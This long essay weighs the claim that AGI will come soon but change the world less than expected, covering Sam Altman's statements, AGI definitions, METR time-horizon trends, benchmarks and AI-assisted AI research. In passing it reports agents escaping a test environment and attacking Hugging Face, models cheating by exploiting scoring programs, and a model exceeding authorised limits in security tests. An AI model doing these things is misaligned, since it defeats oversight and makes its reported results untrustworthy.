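# Near-term AGI and the claim that it will change the world less than expected

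## What is claimed, and what the words mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and several of its competitors say they aim to build one. Researchers and executives disagree about when such a system will exist (some think one already does) and about how it would affect economies and working life.

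In January 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AGI would come fairly soon and would change the world much less than people expected. The combination was unusual, since most people who expect AGI early also expect it to cause an upheaval. But the two claims can be true or false independently, and evidence for one often has little bearing on the other.

### Altman's statements, 2024 to 2026

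Altman made the remark at the World Economic Forum in Davos, in a conversation organised by Bloomberg. VentureBeat reported him as saying that AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future" and would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming*, AGI here meant AI that can do tasks as well as people or a step better. In a second Davos conversation, with Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, Altman said that nobody agreed any more on what AGI meant. He said that when it came, the world would "freak out for two weeks" and then people would go back to their lives.

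He also made bolder claims that week. He told Axios that AI would vastly speed up scientific discovery, which would be "a big, big deal" (*Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in “uncomfortable” ways*, 2024). On a panel, he admitted that "it does feel different this time" because general-purpose cognition is so close to what people value in themselves (Hetzner, *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, 2024). So "much less" was from the start a comparison with a very high expectation.

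Sam Altman put the claim more sharply at the New York Times DealBook Summit on 4 December 2024, where he guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less" (Heath, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, The Verge, 2024). He expected the world to mostly carry on after AGI is built, with faster growth, because there is a long continuation from AGI to superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond any person. He also said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised do not arise at the moment AGI is built. On this version of the claim, AGI could have a small effect when it arrives and an enormous one later.

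Sam Altman's vocabulary shifted during 2025. In January he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by August he was calling the term not useful. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) describes the same change across the industry. In June Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". The singularity is the supposed point at which machine intelligence improves technology too fast for people to foresee what comes next. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarizes his version as a gradual transformation in which each new capability soon becomes routine. The essay held that the takeoff had already begun and that it felt much less strange than it should.

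OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) made the same point about the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer converses well enough to pass for a person. Computers had passed it, and "not much about the world changed". In a later interview, Altman proposed treating AGI the same way, by agreeing that it "went whooshing by" without changing the world much, or with its changes still to come in the long term, and moving on to defining superintelligence. His proposed definition, as Windows Central quotes it, is a system that would do better than any person, even one helped by AI, as President of the United States, head of a major company or head of a very large laboratory.

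In 2026 Altman began making much larger claims about AI's future effects. In April he wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that what people will be able to do with AI will "dwarf" what they could do with steam engines or electricity. In July he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". By November he considered AI mostly smarter than the best scientists and able to do "a lot of parts" of many white-collar jobs, according to The National's *‘No room for debate’ over human control of AI, says Sam Altman* (2026). Soon afterwards, at an Amazon Web Services conference, he called the rate of change "astonishing" and spoke of a new renaissance, according to TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026).

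Altman came to expect fewer job losses, however, and slower change in businesses. He had expected far more white-collar jobs to have vanished by May 2026 and was "delighted to be wrong", he told a banking conference that month; Small (2026) quotes the remark from Reuters in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*. In August he said he had expected the 2023 release of OpenAI's GPT-4 to put software businesses "up for grabs" very quickly. It did not, he said, because "the economy just has so much inertia", Calcalist reported. He now expected the transition to go "smoother and slower", and thought the industry had been "too ambitious on timelines", as quoted by Gizmodo. In an autumn interview at Stanford's business school, he again denied that a "job apocalypse" was coming but warned of substantial short-term disruption, according to Mint's *Sam Altman’s ‘chronic disappointment’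 with MBA students*.

In September 2026 Altman also expressed caution about the speed of the research itself. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman told Axios (2026) on 2 September that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody", and that he suspected progress in alignment and safety would now set the pace of research. Later that month Dario Amodei, who heads the rival laboratory Anthropic, called on the industry to pace the frontier, meaning to hold back the most advanced models while safeguards catch up. Altman publicly agreed, the news agency ANI reported. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) summarises an essay that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed on 30 November, which proposes limits on how smart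 superintelligence may become relative to people.

Altman therefore still holds the part of the 2024 view that concerns pace. He expects habit and institutions to slow the change in jobs and firms, and he can point to a failed forecast of his own. But he no longer talks as though AGI, or what follows it, will matter little. He describes a technology that outdoes electricity and needs limits so that people don't lose control of the future, which doesn't fit the claim that it will change the world less than expected. He also sells the systems, and calm about jobs suits his company about as well as excitement about science does, so his statements are better evidence of what the claim is than of whether it is true.

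### Arrival and effect

The half of the claim about arrival concerns invention, meaning whether and when a laboratory produces a system with certain abilities. The half about effect also depends on application, which is building products on the new ability, and adoption, which is people and firms deciding to use those products. Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy diffusion, including the changes in work and organisation that make the technology productive. If a hospital buys a model for reading scans but every scan still waits in the same queue to be signed off, the hospital has adopted the model but diffusion has barely begun. Altman's comparison was with people who kept going to Blockbuster's video shops when Netflix was already posting DVDs.

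Combining early or late arrival with large or small effects gives four positions. Amodei is a clear example of someone who expects early arrival and large effects. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that what he calls powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might then compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. Altman's talk of the singularity in 2026 fits the same position. Altman's Davos and DealBook remarks, however, predict early arrival and small effects, at least for the period just after AGI arrives.

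The researcher Ege Erdil represents the "later and large" position. He argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI able to take over remote work in general is probably decades away. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), he and Tamay Besiroglu had judged growth many times faster than today's plausible once AI can broadly substitute for human labour. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly the "later and small" position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), though they would call the effects slow rather than small, because they compare AI with electricity and expect its effects to spread over decades.

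Which position a forecast belongs to depends on when it is read and which years it covers. In 2005 the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045. This was a forecast about the distant future when he published it, but with the same dates it is now a forecast of AGI within about three years. Whether the expected change is "small" also depends on the period. Someone who expects little to change by 2030 and nearly everything to change by 2045 holds two of the four positions at once, and much of the apparent contradiction in Altman's record disappears once the years he is talking about are taken into account.

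### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Business Standard interprets this to mean that the system must be capable across many kinds of work and must do the work without a person directing every step. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has long used a different standard, under which AGI must have all the cognitive capabilities that people have, including the kind of originality that produces new scientific theories.

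The charter's standard is based on economic value, so a system could meet it while failing at many things any child can do, provided those things earn little money. Under Hassabis's standard, a single gap of that sort is disqualifying. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, applied a similar test to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. But the charter's standard is not easier in every respect, because "most economically valuable work", read literally, includes nursing and bricklaying, which a purely cognitive standard leaves out.

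The charter's standard also changes over time. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected in the same article that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can change it too. If AI makes some kind of work very cheap, that work may shrink as a share of total spending, and the tasks that people still do better would then make up a larger share.

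A weaker definition of AGI makes it easier for both halves of Altman's claim, "soon" and "less than expected", to be true together. Definition A is weaker than definition B if every system that meets B also meets A, but not the reverse. The first system to meet A then cannot arrive later than the first to meet B, and it will tend to be less capable, so its immediate effect will tend to be smaller. Besides the definition in its charter, OpenAI has used a looser one, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans, and smarter at what.

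At the other end, a definition that requires AI to have replaced most workers almost guarantees a large effect, because replacing them is a large effect. The charter requires only that AI be able to outperform people at their jobs, and employers may not use that ability. OpenAI relies on this difference between ability and use. Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in June 2026 that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", The Decoder reported, while the company went on pursuing AGI. The clearest case of a definition that includes an effect comes from an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. The Information reported, from documents it had obtained, that the agreement defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. The agreement is not public, according to enlightenedspectator, a newsletter that traces OpenAI's definitions.

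Two statements from OpenAI in early September 2026 show how much depends on the choice. In a podcast released by the technology newsletter Sources on 1 September (*Trailer*), Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", said that it was "close, at least", and denied that declaring it would have any significance. At the launch of Astra on 3 September, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said that people looking back in a few years might well date AGI to this model (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to call Astra AGI, although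 the model had scored almost perfectly on the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in one of two test set-ups.

Brockman and Altman are closer on this point than the headlines made them seem. Both treat AGI as a loosely bounded stretch of continuous progress, so the threshold can be set almost anywhere. If it is set low enough, AGI has arrived, ordinary life goes on, and the 2024 claim is true by definition. Siegler mocked the announcement on roughly these grounds, writing that nothing was going to change overnight and that earlier models' role in supervising Astra's training could prove far more important than the label.

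### What would count as "less than expected"

Altman said that AGI would change the world "much less than we all think", but he quantified neither the change nor the expectation. He later admitted that he had expected upheaval in the software business soon after GPT-4 and large losses of white-collar jobs by 2026. Those expectations are easier to check, but they concerned systems that few people would call AGI, and other people had different expectations. Judging the claim therefore requires specifying whose expectation to use, a date, and a measure. Three measures recur in the evidence: output growth, employment, and effects that output does not capture.

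Output is usually gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment or because they and their equipment achieve more, and economists separate the two with a simple model of production:

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, software), *L* is hours worked, and *α* is capital's share of income, about a third in many rich economies. *A* is total factor productivity, or TFP, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In growth rates, written *g*, the model gives approximately

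$$g_{Y/L} = g_A + \alpha\,(g_K - g_L)$$

If hours stay flat while capital grows by 6% and output by 3%, labour productivity rises by 3%. Extra capital accounts for two percentage points of that and TFP for one. A boom in building data centres can therefore raise labour productivity for a while even if nobody has learned to do anything better, so one has to look at TFP to see whether they have.

The choice of expectation matters most for economic growth. At 2% a year, a fairly ordinary rate for a rich country, an economy doubles its output in 35 years. The boldest forecasts are of explosive growth, commonly defined as at least 30% a year, which would double output in under three years. If AI raised growth from 2% to 4%, output after twenty years would be 47% higher than without it. That would be an extraordinary result for a single technology, but someone who had expected 30% growth could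 still correctly say that AI had changed the world much less than expected.

Employment needs a similar distinction between how many people have work and what their work involves. World Economic Forum's *Davos 2024* (2024) reports that Altman forecast everyone would end up working at "a little bit higher of a level of abstraction", deciding and selecting more and producing less themselves. If he was right, almost every job could change while the employment rate stayed the same. Steady total employment can also hide losses in one group, such as people looking for a first office job, if other groups gain.

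Some effects would barely appear in either set of figures. A mathematical proof adds next to nothing to GDP in the year that somebody finds it, even if later technology depends heavily on it. In September 2026 Altman said that AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if power became concentrated in one person or company. National accounts measure neither. OpenAI's post introducing a programme called AI Futures describes another danger, which OpenAI treats as a failure in the balance of power, in which any malicious individual could easily do great harm to thousands or millions of others. GDP can even rise as a result of harm, because it counts repair work as production and does not subtract the damage.

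## Measured capability trends and the case for AGI within years

Most arguments that AGI is only a few years away begin with a trend line. The best known is from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves. It plots the length of the tasks that leading models can complete against the models' release dates. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, considers this "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*). The line has risen steeply for years. Anyone who uses it to predict when AGI will arrive has to assume that the rise will continue and that the tasks METR tests are similar enough to the rest of human work.

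### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures task difficulty in human hours, not how long the model works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures.

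METR begins with tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can score. METR pays professionals who average about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. It uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable timings. Next it gives an AI model software tools, runs it six times on each task and records which runs succeed.

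The last step is a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it as a logistic regression on the logarithm of that time, which can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of *t* lowers the odds of success by the same factor.

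The 50% is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the test, and METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So running the model again after a failure often won't help, because many failures come from tasks it can't do at all.

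### From three and a half minutes to sixteen hours

In January, METR (2026) published Time Horizon 1.1, a second version of the test with 228 tasks instead of 170. The first five rows of the table come from that release. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to the chart in May.

| Model | Release or test date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
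| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The first and last rows are about eight doublings apart over three years, or one doubling every four and a half months. The published doubling times vary with the starting year. METR finds a doubling every 196 days since 2019, which is a little over six months, though it usually rounds this to seven. The doubling time falls to 131 days when only models since 2023 are counted, and to 89 days when only those since 2024 are.

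The measured trend also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old test and is 131 on the new one. The new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. In March METR also corrected a statistical mistake, which reduced recent estimates by up to 20%. This hardly affects the trend, since a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling.

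In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), William Fithian reanalyzed the same data without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time made tasks hardly any harder for the models, while outside that range the relation was close to what METR had assumed. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The models of 2023 and 2024 were crossing this easier range, so some of the measured speed of progress in those years comes from the scale. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, and from there to Claude Opus 4.5 the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. Fithian's correction makes the early progress less impressive, but it doesn't show that recent progress is slow.

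### Extrapolating to a month and a year of work

If the trend continues, a horizon of *h₀* will reach a target of *h* after log₂(*h*/*h₀*) doublings. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from the March 2026 horizon of 16 hours. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. A work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away, which would take 28 or 49 months at those same rates.

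The interval around the Mythos figure shifts these dates considerably:

| Horizon in March 2026 | Work-month, doubling every 4 months | Work-month, every 7 months | Work-year, every 4 months | Work-year, every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | August 2027 | September 2028 | November 2028 | October 2030 |
| 16 hours | May 2027 | March 2028 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| 55 hours | September 2026 | February 2027 | December 2027 | March 2029 |

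The ends of the interval are 2.7 doublings apart, so the choice of starting point shifts any date by up to 11 months at the faster rate and 19 at the slower. The choice of doubling time matters more for more distant targets. Starting from 16 hours, it shifts the work-month date by 10 months and the work-year date by 21. One date in the table has already passed, which suggests that forecasts based on a measurement near the limit of the test are imprecise. Still, most of the dates fall before 2030. The work-year date would fall well into the 2030s only if the trend slowed or the measurements were wrong by a very large factor.

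METR found that an exponential fit its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because there is no slowdown in the data from which to estimate the ceiling. That reason is sound, but the lower half of an S-shaped curve looks like exponential growth, so the fit can't rule out a later slowdown.

An AI system that can complete tasks that take a person a month or a year would not necessarily be AGI under any of the usual definitions. People choose these lengths because much professional work comes in projects of that size. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and human researchers checked, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say the assumptions behind longer timelines would need revision once AI systems can autonomously complete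 software projects of several weeks.

### The Epoch index and the short lives of benchmarks

METR's chart covers a narrow set of tasks, which would be a serious weakness if it were the only evidence of rapid progress. The research institute Epoch AI tracks a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, on a single scale. GPT-4 scored about 126 in 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model's score as 167 in September 2026. Progress since 2024 has been roughly 15 points a year, nearly twice the earlier pace.

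Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that about five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings, or one every four months, which matches METR's faster rate. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because people derived the rule from models that METR had already tested. But the index kept rising at about the same pace after models reached the longest tasks in METR's suite.

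Individual benchmarks show the same progress more dramatically. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch replaced the set in June 2026 with a corrected version of 43 problems, and in September Astra scored 98% on it by OpenAI's count. Astra soon solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated fourteen months after its launch, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models. Sarma and colleagues say that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years.

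ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that tests how efficiently a system picks up new skills, stayed difficult for an even shorter time. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives 0.50% as the best score of any leading model at the benchmark's release in March. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes a model the state of the puzzle and returns its moves. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, whereas the Provider Adapter let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing what it keeps in memory. Live Science reports that rival developers have no access to the Provider Adapter harness.

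The 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The 99.9% better reflects what a company can achieve with a model and its software together, which is relevant because nobody will deploy a bare model as AGI. In the test that produced the 99.9%, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. But the puzzles are closed and deterministic, so the same move always has the same effect. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, gave this kind of limit as a reason a perfect score would not prove AGI.

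Saturation also exaggerates the speed of progress. As the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out, the questions in most benchmarks are similar in difficulty, so a moderate gain in ability raises a model's score from near zero to near 100%. Astra's results on other benchmarks were less impressive. OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests agents on business tasks across several applications. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored no higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the firm's overall index and ranked lower on a set of workplace tasks from 44 occupations.

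Since October 2026, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2, Google has released Gemini 4 Neon, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). OpenAI says that the new Astra scores 5.2 points higher than the September version on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at less than a third of the cost. According to Zvi, the new Astra ties with Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds to its title the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

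In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. This was a small trial at one organisation whose staff do unusually exacting research. Still, if a top score on the index meant that a model could take over a job, one would expect the two leading models to have met Epoch's standard.

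### Reliability, long tasks and cheating

Many people first object to the 50% success threshold in METR's chart, since a worker who completed half of his assignments would not keep his job for long. The horizon at 80% success is much shorter. METR put GPT-5's at 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) on the forum LessWrong. Fitting the equation above to these figures gives a *β* of about 0.56 and a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. The 99% figure is only an illustration, because METR says that measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but it does show how far a model can be from the reliability that some employers need.

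METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.2 months. If the rates stay alike, requiring more reliability delays the forecast by a fixed amount. Naam reads METR's chart as giving Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, two doublings below its 50% horizon of 16 hours. On the faster trend, an 80% horizon of one work-month would therefore come eight months after a 50% horizon of the same length, around the beginning of 2028. The objection is a good reason to move the dates but not a strong reason to abandon the extrapolation at 80% reliability, though nobody has shown that the same holds at 99%.

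The shortage of long tasks is more damaging. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January test take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with this suite, which is why the Mythos figure is a lower bound. If the estimated lengths were all wrong by the same factor of two, every date would move by only one doubling time. But the extrapolation to a work-year covers a range where the January test has next to no evidence, and long tasks could become harder in ways that short ones don't reveal, as Fithian's flat stretch shows for the opposite case. The November update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which should help with the lack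 of evidence.

Cheating also complicates measurement, because a model can sometimes get credit by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review to correct the scores. It found cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and called the time horizon figures it published in June 2026 not robust. Cheated runs are hard to score because counting one as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure ignores the possibility that the model could have done the task honestly.

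Optimists can fairly say that this makes the figure for one model unreliable but doesn't affect the rest of the series. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, also seems to have behaved better. Live Science reports that in OpenAI's own security evaluations, Sol exceeded its authorised limits in almost half of the test cases and Astra in none. Still, a system that looks for loopholes when a task gets hard is of limited use to an employer who can't check everything, and good scores on automatically checked tasks are weak evidence of whether a system will do that.

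### From test tasks to a job

METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It measures task length by timing people who are new to the project, like a new hire or a freelance contractor, and an experienced employee could often do the same task much faster. Most real work also involves other people and goals that a program can't score. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole.

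Naam tries to measure the gap with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI use in their own laboratories. He finds that the models handled tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. He had adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. By the estimates he cites, experts' familiarity with their own work might explain a factor of up to ten, which would leave a threefold or fourfold gap.

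Exponential growth closes even the larger gap fairly soon. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam answers that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict. If he is right, the reply fails, because real-world ability would keep falling further behind. But June to October is a short period, and researchers may hand over harder or vaguer work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate even if the models were progressing. For now, his comparison is better evidence of how capable the models are in practice than of how fast they are improving.

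### Hanson's argument about breadth

The economist Robin Hanson made a broader objection on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in November 2026. He was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which had found that AI was speeding up progress at that company. Hanson doubts that the acceleration is real, but argues that even if it were, its effects would stay small for a long time as long as the gains are mostly in mathematics and coding. Models improve fastest in those fields because a program can automatically check a proof or a piece of software, which isn't possible for most other work.

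Hanson compares two countries. One trains its students only in mathematics and gives the best of them its most important jobs, which might work quite well because people who learn mathematics easily tend to learn other things easily. The other tries to get rich by selling mathematical advice to the world and fails because there isn't much demand for it. An AI laboratory resembles the first country if intelligence consists of a few general ways of learning, since a system that becomes brilliant at mathematics should then soon master law or management. It resembles the second if intelligence is a large collection of separate skills, each of which developers have to build up. Hanson thinks the second is more likely, and he expects that even a runaway improvement in mathematics and coding would take decades to spread through the economy.

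He also draws on evidence from the labour market. If AI had greatly improved programmers' productivity, he says, economists would expect the total wages paid to programmers to rise noticeably, and they haven't. One of his readers replied that the value of coding agents has been obvious for only about a year, so few firms have yet taken it into account in their pay reviews and hiring plans. Another described a programmer who uses AI to make a shared software library three times faster but can't get the change past colleagues who don't trust code they haven't understood. Both replies are plausible. If they are right, the models may be very capable, but their effects come slowly, which is close to what Hanson wanted to show.

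AI capabilities in other fields may follow a trend similar to coding's, but later. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels, though much of the data was weaker than for software. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a field's horizon is 100 times shorter than coding's but grows at the same rate, the field is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach coding's current level in a little over two years if horizons double every four months, or just under four years if they double every seven.

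The November results support Hanson, however, on the kind of work he has in mind. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Zvi mentions a similar case in TASTE, Anthropic's benchmark of judgement in AI safety research. Without a shortcut that models had been using, scores fall over time, and OpenAI's models score below chance. He adds that the "right" answers may just reflect Anthropic's opinions, and a score below chance does suggest disagreement more than ignorance.

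These are single tests, and only a series of them over a year or two could show whether judgement improves slowly or hardly at all. The answer matters a great deal for AGI under Hassabis's definition, which requires this sort of originality. It matters less under a looser definition, or for whether systems that excel only at code and mathematics could help invent better ones. The laboratories' own records offer more direct evidence on that last question.

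### Doubts about the method

Some researchers think the present kind of model will never reach AGI, regardless of the trends. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in an interview with the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026. He has long argued that intelligence needs an internal model of the physical world, which a system can't get from text. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 is a problem for this argument, because the puzzles require a system to work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, though these environments are far simpler than a kitchen or a building site. LeCun's claim is also more about the method than the date, so AGI could still arrive within years if somebody finds the missing method.

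Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that agents still lacked several abilities expected of an employee, including the ability to learn continually from experience. Models with horizons of many hours did not exist at the time. His forecast deserves somewhat less weight now because it predates Mythos and Astra, and progress on the measured tasks has been fast in the year since.

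The particular gap he named is harder to dismiss, because METR's method doesn't test for it. The model and the person whose time sets the scale both start every task with no prior context. An employee in her second year at a firm is better at the job than she was in her first week, but a model's time horizon can grow from minutes to months without showing whether the model also improves with experience on the job.

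## Evidence from inside the laboratories on AI speeding up AI research

AI research is mostly cognitive work, and much of it is programming and mathematics, where the models have improved fastest. If AI systems do enough of this research, each generation will help build a better one, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. This would bring AGI sooner than the trend lines suggest, because people did nearly all the research behind those trends.

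A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could also undermine the claim that AGI will matter little at first. Altman's version of that claim relies on a long period between AGI and superintelligence, which a fast loop would shorten. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, Narayanan (2026) called his "normal technology" view of AI correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". A strong loop is the most obvious candidate for such a discontinuity, though he said he is not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement.

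### The developers' own measures

Anthropic publishes more figures about itself than the other laboratories do. Its *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its working software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

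Code is also only part of research. In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The figure rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research institute GovAI, describes how the index works in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Anthropic divided its model research into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes up, and used its own models to rate how far Claude had automated each one. It has not published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so nobody outside the company can check the 26% figure.

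OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Here too, OpenAI measured its own progress, and the results were mixed. Help Net Security reported that agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. Naam's estimate that OpenAI's real-world horizon is growing slowly also suggests less progress than the announcement does. The company's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

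Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the whole research process from outside the laboratories in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. A second run of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges may have been harsher because they had already answered the questions in their own way. Still, these results are what one would expect if the developers' figures are roughly right about programming but are weak evidence about research judgement.

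### METR's investigation of Anthropic

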